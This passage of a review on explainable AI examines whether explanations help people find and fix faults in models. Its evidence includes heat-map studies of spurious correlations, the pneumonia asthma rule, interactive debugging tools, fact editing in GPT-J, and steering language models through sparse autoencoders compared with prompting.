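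In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance. In the final stage they got 52% right, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first, though with so few physicians, chance may account for part of the gap. Deciding first can help only if the first decision is good. People could price an odd apartment fairly well without a model, but in the final stage of the heart-sound trial, the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have led physicians to a wrong first answer that they then kept.

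The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Even so, it is worrying that most of the physicians repeatedly overruled the AI without concluding that it had broken down. All the outputs in the final stage were wrong, and on average the physicians rejected more than half of them. Yet only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked.

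## Finding hidden faults in a system

The physicians in the heart-sound trial judged one output at a time, but an operator who finds a fault can deal with all the outputs it affects by keeping certain cases away from the system or withdrawing it. Relying on a watermark, as in the radiologist's example, is a realistic fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia network that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Such a network can do well in testing because the test images often contain the same markers as the training images.

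### A source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two highly accurate classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, that recognised horses in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The researchers drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had one.

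The researchers then edited photographs to check. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heat map had shown them what to test, and the edits confirmed that the older model relied on the tag.

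Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups similar maps. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four groups: one for horses and riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for source tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The software also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 types of object. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected. However, the people who found it were experts using their own method,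 and nobody knows how many other faults they overlooked.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system produced rules that people could read, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

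The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 probability of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers were sure the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

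Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. The model adds up one curve per input and ten terms for pairs of inputs, so people can see everything that goes into a prediction. It had learned the asthma pattern, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got earlier and more aggressive care. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the team believes the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

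This is better evidence for readable models than for summaries of opaque ones, since nobody found the fault by explaining the neural network. A response curve for asthma might have revealed the fault, but only to someone who drew that curve and knew enough medicine to see the danger. The team also didn't need to understand the network to withdraw it, because finding one fault in a similar model was enough.

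### Faults planted on purpose

Successful cases don't show how often explanations miss a fault. To measure that, researchers can build a fault into a model and see whether the explanations reveal it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training. They applied 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

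The paper also reports scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but these are less informative because the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background. A method could therefore score well partly because its own output had shaped the ideal map.

The maps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a model trained with the right labels. When they reset the upper layers of another network to random values, some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so a tester could not have told from them that the network was broken.

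The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model, 2 for one that relied on the background and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Testers rejected the last model mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background, and some recommended it even though most said the map did not highlight what they expected. Every tester saw a map, so the study couldn't measure how much the maps helped.

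### Testers who did not know what to look for

The researchers in these tests knew what they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the tester doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate the age group of a child's bones from hand X-rays, and planted one of three signals in the images of one age group: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also planted signals in knee X-rays and dog photographs. To classify each model as faulty or sound, they added the signal to images that the model had put in other groups. They counted the model as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of those images into the group associated with the signal, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

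On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's heat maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blur, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. Maps from a sound model still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for the tag, even though the tag did not matter to it, so a tester might have wrongly rejected that model.

A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault in that case. Their figures are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods the maps from faulty and sound hand X-ray models were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). But a tester normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare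 types of explanation. Even if the maps differ measurably, a tester still has to notice and understand the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly the model's output depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the tester defines with example images. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Scores for concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not reveal the fault. The second kind lists the training images that most influenced an output.

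The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told some participants that a model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the others. These are the median recommendations, again from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
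| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. The explanations still helped the others somewhat. People with no warning and no explanation gave both models a median rating of 4, while those with heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty one a 3. A rating of 3 could lead a cautious company to run more tests, but it would not stop one in a hurry to sell.

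### Predicting what a classifier will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps teach people how a classifier behaves. Across its experiments, 1,150 participants studied images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new images without seeing any maps. While studying, some saw real heat maps, some saw none, and some saw sham maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image independently of the classifier.

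One classifier, like the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, told huskies from wolves by the background of the image. After three rounds of training, people without heat maps predicted 62.9% of its answers correctly. People who had studied maps from Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, predicted 84.1%. Those given sham maps predicted 61.4%, so the benefit did not come from having something extra to look at. Two of the five other methods tested also helped significantly.

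However, none of the six methods significantly improved predictions about a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps locate the evidence without identifying it. People can guess the rule when a map highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ears, they can't tell whether the shape, size or colour matters. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help, and on the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods scored among the best.

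Finding the fault was also easier in the husky experiment than in ordinary testing. The classifier had got half of the images people studied wrong, so it was hard to miss that the obvious rule failed. With a network that is right 95% of the time, a tester would see far fewer mistakes.

### When people already know the right rule

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, gave 17 students a much simpler task. The students watched an AI system learn to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels, and knew from the start that an image was positive if its two top corners were white. They saw three sessions of five images each. The images and predictions were the same every time, with three wrong answers followed by two right ones, and only the explanations differed:

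| Explanation shown | Believed it had learned the right rule | Believed it had learned to classify correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 65% |
| Highlights settled on the two top corners | 65% | 77% |
| Highlights never settled on the corners | 12% | 29% |

There were so few participants that 12% is only two people, but the differences are large. The students used the explanations sensibly, since two right answers in a row are weak evidence that a system has learned a rule. They were ideally placed to do this because they knew exactly which two pixels should matter. A radiologist can't list everything that should matter in an X-ray, even though they know that a watermark shouldn't. The study measured only what students believed. They would presumably have trusted the highlights just as much if the highlights had been unfaithful to the classifier.

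### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

To confirm a suspected fault, a hospital can pick images that contain the watermark, check whether the heat maps highlight it, then remove it and see whether the scores change. A few dozen images may be enough. To discover a fault that nobody suspects, someone first has to come across it. If a share q of the images contains the spurious feature, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen images is

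1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The source tag appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs, so a tester who checks 14 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 1% of images have the feature, the tester needs to check 299 for the same chance. The tester must then notice the highlighted spot and realise that it has no bearing on the task. This is easy for a tag in the corner but much harder for a blur or an exposure setting in a chest X-ray, which affects the same pixels as the lungs.

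*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of 15 studies on language software, describes a similar trade-off. Explanations of single outputs take a lot of effort to check, while summaries of the whole model can hide details. One tool that used only such summaries worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining a group of outputs together, such as all the false alarms. They had not seen any study in their field try this.

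Software can do some of the searching for faults. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions, have AI models describe them, and list the descriptions that recur. In datasets where the researchers controlled the spurious correlations, this method reliably uncovered faults such as a model's reliance on laughter to detect applause. This is an advance over methods that require people to guess the fault first, because someone who never thought of laughter can find it on the list.

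Delzer and Bender recently got more mixed results when they tried the grouping method of Lapuschkin and colleagues on small datasets in which the telling exceptions were rare. The method performed poorly with this imbalance and with complex features. For example, one classifier could use a person's gender to guess whether they were blond, but gender shows in beards, make-up and hairstyles, so the heat maps don't share a single spot.

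In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the explanations would expose the problem to someone who did not know about it. But in its example, the explanation for a model trained on clean recordings also gave some weight to the cough, the kind of false alarm Adebayo and colleagues warned about.

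### Subgroup errors and altered cases

An operator can often find a fault without any explanation, by comparing error rates between groups of cases. For example, one of Delzer and Bender's dataset designs has two equally sized classes, with a spurious feature in 98% of the images in one class and 2% in the other. A model that uses only this feature is right on 98% of all images. But if the operator splits each class into images with and without the feature, the model gets every image right in two of the four groups and every image wrong in the other two, so its average accuracy across the groups is 50%.

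*UNMASK* (2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for text classifiers. For a cue associated with a certain label, it takes cases where that label would be wrong and checks whether the model still chooses it more often when the cue is present. A hospital could do the same with X-rays of healthy patients. Suppose the network flags 30 of 100 X-rays with the watermark and 10 of 100 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The clinic's healthy patients may differ in other ways, so the hospital should then add the watermark to other images or remove it, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari and as *UNMASK* does with altered cases after its screening.

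Checking error rates by subgroup also has limits. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, and the groups have to be large enough. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups. A model that gets half of such images wrong would still get both right a quarter of the time. Neither study by Adebayo and colleagues gave testers subgroup error rates in place of explanations, so neither shows whether error rates or explanations would have exposed more faults.

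A hospital already records the clinic, scanner and ward for each image, so it can compare false alarms by clinic even if nobody has thought of watermarks. If one clinic has unusually many false alarms, knowing that can be enough for the hospital to stop using the network there before anyone knows the cause. Heat maps may then help to find the cause.

Comparing error rates would not have exposed the asthma fault, however. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, so a model that predicted a low risk for them would have looked accurate for that group. The records did not show what would have happened without intensive care. Someone had to look at what the model had learned and know how hospitals treat asthma to see the danger.

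## Changing the system through its explanation

After finding the asthma rule, the researchers in the 1990s decided not to use their neural networks on patients. An operator who wants to keep using a faulty system has to change it. Some researchers try to let people do this by editing the explanation. For example, someone who sees that a network relies on a watermark can mark the watermark as irrelevant, and software then alters the network to match.

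### Editing the words a classifier uses

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a system of this kind for email. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a method that gives each folder c a score:

score(c) = Pr(c) × Π_n Pr(w_n | c)^f_n

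Pr(c) is the folder's share of the messages filed so far, and f_n is the number of times word n occurs in the new message. The message goes to the folder with the higher score. The probability of each word comes from a count:

Pr(w_n | c) = (p_nc + F_nc) / (Σ_x p_xc + Σ_x F_xc)

F_nc is how often word n occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The term p_nc adds imaginary occurrences, normally one per word. Without it, a single word that the folder had never contained would reduce the score to zero.

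EluciDebug displays each word as a pair of bars, one per folder, whose heights reflect these probabilities. When a user drags a bar upwards, the software raises p_nc. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and three of those occurrences are "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup. The word's probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 40) = 0.08. Raising p_nc from 1 to 11 increases the probability to 14/60 = 0.23, so each "stanley" counts almost three times as much towards hockey. As a side effect, the larger denominator lowers the probability of every other word in the hockey folder by a sixth.

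Users can also add or remove words and undo any change. The software immediately re-sorts the messages and marks those whose predicted folder has changed, so users can see what each edit did.

Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to make the classifier as accurate as they could in 30 minutes. The classifier started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people used the full prototype. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only correct the classifier by moving messages into the right folder. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of messages sorted into a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that were sorted into it. A perfect classifier scores 1.

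| | Full prototype | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the full prototype also added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and adjusted the weights 18.3 times. They discarded most of the ten words the software started with. The gain per action somewhat overstates their advantage, because the first corrections tend to help most and the labelling group made many more. But they still did as well or better when the researchers compared the groups after the same number of actions.

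The bottom row of the table shows the opposite result. During the experiment, the labelling group's classifiers used only ten words at a time, which the software picked as the most informative. Afterwards, the researchers retrained each participant's classifier on all the words in the messages that participant had labelled, which is closer to how text classifiers normally work. The labelling group then scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

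This retraining used only the labels, not the word edits, so the row compares 182 labels with 47. In the group that had the full prototype, the edited classifiers scored 0.85, while the participants' labels alone scored 0.87 once the classifier could use every word. Editing therefore seems mostly to have made up for the short word list, which Kulesza and colleagues had chosen so that the explanation would not overwhelm people. Editing is more useful when there are few messages to label, for example when someone creates a folder for a new project.

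The full prototype also seemed to improve understanding. Its users scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, while the labelling group scored 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. However, only the prototype group had a list of important words to consult during the test, so some of the difference may come from the list rather than from what people had learned. Neither group did well on questions about the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although the prototype displayed it in a bar chart.

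People who scored higher on the test built somewhat better classifiers, with a correlation of 0.28. That figure combines the two groups, so it may partly reflect one group having the better tool. The main result has the same problem, because the full prototype supplied explanations and word editing together, so the experiment can't separate the value of seeing the weights from that of being able to change them.

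### Varying explanations and feedback separately

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), did separate them in two online experiments with 180 people each, again using naive Bayes to sort hockey and baseball emails. The first experiment used a weak classifier, trained on 16 emails and 76.5% accurate, and the second a strong one, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate.

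Each participant reviewed 20 emails with the classifier's predictions. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the predicted sport, and a third named three words that should decide the matter. The researchers applied the feedback only after the study. They added the labelled emails to the training data, and for each named word they raised its weight by 20% for the chosen sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. Accuracy rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

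| Feedback | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Words | 9.7 | 1.4 |

Seeing explanations changed these gains by less than 0.2 points. People who saw the highlighted words repeated more of them in their feedback (28% versus 21% with the weak classifier, and 52% versus 40% with the strong one), but their feedback was no more useful.

In these experiments, the results came from participants' ability to adjust the classifier rather than from its explanations. Participants already knew the vocabulary of both sports and could sort more than 90% of the emails correctly themselves, so they could teach the classifier without knowing what it had learned. A radiologist, by contrast, would not think to tell a network to ignore a watermark without first learning that the network uses it.

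The design also let participants name words that should count but not words that the classifier should stop using, even though the second kind of correction depends most on an explanation. EluciDebug's users could do both, and removed words freely. Smith-Renner and colleagues also didn't update the classifier during the task, so participants could not use the explanations to check whether a correction had worked and then try another. The finding that explanations added almost nothing therefore applies to a single round of teaching by people who know the subject.

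Explanations did make people's opinions of the classifiers more accurate. When participants described how frustrating they would find the weak classifier, 81% of those who had seen explanations called it not good enough, compared with 26% of those who had not. For the strong classifier, 80% of those who had seen explanations called it good enough, compared with 65% of those who had not. This is evidence against the idea that explanations only reassure people.

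The exact percentages are doubtful, because the researchers got them by sorting open-ended answers and they do not fit the paper's own totals. Only 40% of all participants in the first experiment fell into the "not good enough" category, and 49% in the second fell into "good enough", so the higher figures probably merge several categories. The rating scales support the shift for the weak classifier, since people who saw explanations were more frustrated with it, trusted it less and were less willing to use it. For the strong classifier, explanations had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings. The highlighting may also have made the weak classifier look worse than it was, because the highlighted words could be ones that pointed to the other sport.

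A hospital choosing between two networks could benefit from this kind of judgement even if its staff could not improve either one. But many participants misunderstood whether a system would improve by itself. Of the 60 people who could not give the weak classifier any feedback, 53% predicted that it would now correctly label an email it had previously mislabelled. Only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. An operator who expects a system to correct its own mistakes has little reason to report a fault to the vendor.

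### Training a network to ignore marked inputs

Naive Bayes has a separate number for every word, so the software knows where to put an edit. A neural network has no single number for a watermark. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, dealt with this by adding the correction to the quantity that training minimises:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ_1 Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ_2 Σ_i θ_i²

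The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to class k in case n, and y_nk is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term contains the correction. A person sets A_nd to 1 if input d should not matter in case n, and to 0 otherwise. Training then pushes the slope of the output with respect to each marked input towards zero, and λ_1 determines how strongly.

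To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. The same network trained on images without squares had a test accuracy of 96%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to that level.

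They also combined medical records of breast tumours with unrelated measurements of iris flowers. A network that learned from both got 92% of test cases right, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements. When they trained the network with the penalty on those measurements, removing them made almost no difference.

People do not have to mark every case. A third dataset contained small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules. The network switched rules when about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, were marked. If every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough. But when Ross and colleagues penalised both rules, the network did no better than guessing. So the penalty can make a network stop using a watermark, but it can only help if the images also contain something better to use.

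Choosing λ_1 is also hard. Engineers normally try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. If those data contain the same watermark as the training data, this procedure favours a network that still relies on the watermark. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ_1 until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ_1 is much too high, the right answers have little effect on training, and the network's predictions are no better than guesses.

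When nobody knows which inputs to mark, they suggest training one network, marking the inputs it is most sensitive to, training another that has to avoid them, and repeating the process. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, the second network performed as well as one trained on clean images, although some later ones went back to using the squares. The expert still has to recognise a good explanation, but no longer has to guess the fault in advance.

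A penalty on slopes has the same weakness as a gradient explanation: it covers only small changes. A network's output might change very little when the watermark gets slightly brighter but a lot when someone removes it. A hospital would therefore need to test the retrained network on images with the watermark added or removed, much as Ross and colleagues tested theirs on random squares. The hospital must also be able to mark the fault, which is much harder for a blur than for a watermark.

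Later researchers made this kind of correction interactive. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) review the results in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. Some systems change the training data instead of using the penalty. In Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, a person points out the part of a case that should not matter, and the software adds copies of the case with that part altered and the label unchanged. FIND is stricter and lets people disable features that a text classifier has learned. RRC and ProtoPDebug keep the penalty but have people correct concepts or typical parts of an image, which are easier to judge than pixels.

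Kulesza and colleagues proposed that explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming people, and that users should be able to act on them, undo changes and see the effects. Teso and colleagues note that no general method yet meets all these requirements. EluciDebug shows one reason, since its short word list made the explanation easier to read but reduced accuracy.

### Locating a fact and changing it

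Heat maps and word lists leave out almost all of the values and calculations inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these, partly in the hope of controlling them. If coarse explanations fail because they omit too much, more detailed ones should give operators more control. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on language models, which pass text through a stack of layers to predict what comes next.

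Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps someone to change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used a method called causal tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. When the researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", this drops to 0.001. They then restore the original internal values in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

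tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is 0.499/0.922 = 0.54, which suggests that those layers carry much of the information.

The researchers then used the editing method ROME to rewrite the weights in one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. If editing works best where the model stores the fact, layers with a large tracing effect should be the easiest to edit. At layer 6, where people normally use ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

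Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But an engineer who always edited layer 6 would have done just as well without tracing. Hase and colleagues found a similar result when they checked whether an edit carried over to rephrased questions and left related facts unchanged, such as which country Marseille is in after an edit about Paris.

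They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most on an artificial task that closely resembled tracing, in which the researchers edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. Tracing shows where the information is during normal operation, which may not be where a change will have the desired effect. The study covers only short factual statements and two models that are small by current standards, and the researchers think interpretability will probably help with editing in some cases. In this study, however, a detailed and apparently accurate explanation did not help them decide what to change.

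### Steering from inside compared with asking

Another approach is to change a model's internal values while it runs. One popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal values x into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)  and  x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here z holds the strength of each feature, σ sets weak ones to zero, and x̂ is an approximate reconstruction of x. People or other language models label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, for example "references to coffee". To steer the model, an engineer sets feature f to a chosen strength α and adds back whatever the reconstruction missed. Since the decoding step is linear, this amounts to

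x_new = x + (α − z_f) · d_f

where d_f is the feature's row in W_dec. In 2024, Anthropic used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make its model Claude keep returning to the subject.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared such methods on four small language models. They tried to make the models mention one of ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess or yoga, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. They measured how often the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and whether the text still made sense.

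The logit lens and the tuned lens, which translate internal values into the words they make more likely, worked best of the internal methods. They succeeded roughly 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while the text stayed about as coherent as normal. With stronger steering, the models repeated themselves. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the two lenses, and all of the internal methods did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic.

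Bhalla and colleagues blame the autoencoders' results largely on inaccurate labels. A feature labelled as coffee might respond to beans, so strengthening it only sometimes produces text about coffee. The probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a topic from a model's internal values, were right 100% of the time on both training and test sentences. They were still poor at steering, probably because they had learned patterns that accompany a topic in the training sentences but don't cause the model to produce it.

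The results were less consistent when the goal was more complex: making models write in French, use gendered language or refer to religion. One steered model wrote that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim". Prompting generally worked better than the internal methods, especially for French, and none of those methods was reliable across goals and models.

*AxBench* reached a similar conclusion with a much larger set of topics. In it, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, sampled 500 concepts for each of four sets of tests on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. An AI judge rated every response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

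score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three ratings makes the overall score 0. A model that mentions a bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0, which matches the requirement that control should not cause unwanted changes elsewhere.

Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and did worse than even a very simple method that takes the model's average internal values on text with a concept, subtracts its average on text without it, and adds the difference when steering. Wu and colleagues did better with a new method, ReFT-r1, which learns to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time. It came close to prompting and finetuning, which suggests that internal steering works better when researchers train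 it for that purpose than when they take it from an explanation designed to be read.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features with the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. To be labelled "baseball", for example, a feature must be active in many baseball posts and few others. With these labels, the autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but not quite as well as prompting. This supports the suspicion that poor labels caused much of the earlier failure. However, they kept only features that also scored well on a measure of steering ability, and then only the 50 best matches. An operator who needs to control a particular behaviour may not find such a feature for it.

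They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage because these models learned to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to judge how well an autoencoder describes a model, but an operator who wants a result has no reason to ignore an easier method that works better. The comparison would be different for a behaviour that instructions cannot reliably control, and Wu and colleagues note that users can get around both prompting and finetuning. It would also be different for the pneumonia network, which takes no instructions. The closer comparison there is with finetuning, which also beat most of the internal methods.

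Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, that people still cannot reliably control what neural networks do. They consider it unclear whether current methods that work on a model's internals are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural testing doesn't address well.

### What the operator is able to change

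Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that many of these failures arise because most explanation methods do not specify an object of control, meaning what someone can modify, who may modify it and within what limits. A developer might want to change a model's weights or training data, while a doctor might want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. If an explanation doesn't fit the changes its reader can make, it may give them nothing to act on, or lead to a change that breaks something else, even if it is accurate and informative.

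The methods in this section differ widely in this respect:

| Method | What someone changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| EluciDebug | The weight of a word | Any user |
| Penalty on marked inputs | Marks on training cases | Someone who can retrain the model |
| ROME | The weights in one layer | Someone who has the weights |
| Feature steering | Internal values during each run | Someone who controls how the model runs |
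| Prompting | The instructions | Anyone who can write them |

A radiologist using a vendor's network has none of these options. If a heat map highlights a watermark, the radiologist can only use it as evidence to support a request to the vendor, so the hospital's control depends on the contract as well as the heat map.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners, who had similar difficulties. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and 15 found it hard to explain the results to end users. Their reasons for choosing a method included ease of use or good documentation (18), popularity (16) and support from rigorous research (10). Only four had evaluated their explanations with a user study.

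Researchers seldom run such studies either. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined their goal. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so the smaller percentages could be off by a fair amount. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

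Asking people what they would do with an explanation can reveal, before anyone builds the software, that the explanation gives them nothing to control. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or course placements. They recorded 60 kinds of action and linked them to 12 kinds of information. Many of the actions did not involve the AI system at all, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to a student's family. Others took place only in the person's mind. One doctor, asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, struggled to think of anything and said, "I think I would trust the application more." This answer suggests to a designer that the information may reassure users without giving them control. The interviews recorded only what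 people expected to do, so they cannot show how often this happens in practice.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle goals and tests before they produce more methods. They answer three objections, including that the field is too young for this and should discard its broken methods and try new ones. They reply that they are asking only for clear goals to judge future methods against, not for theorems about existing methods.

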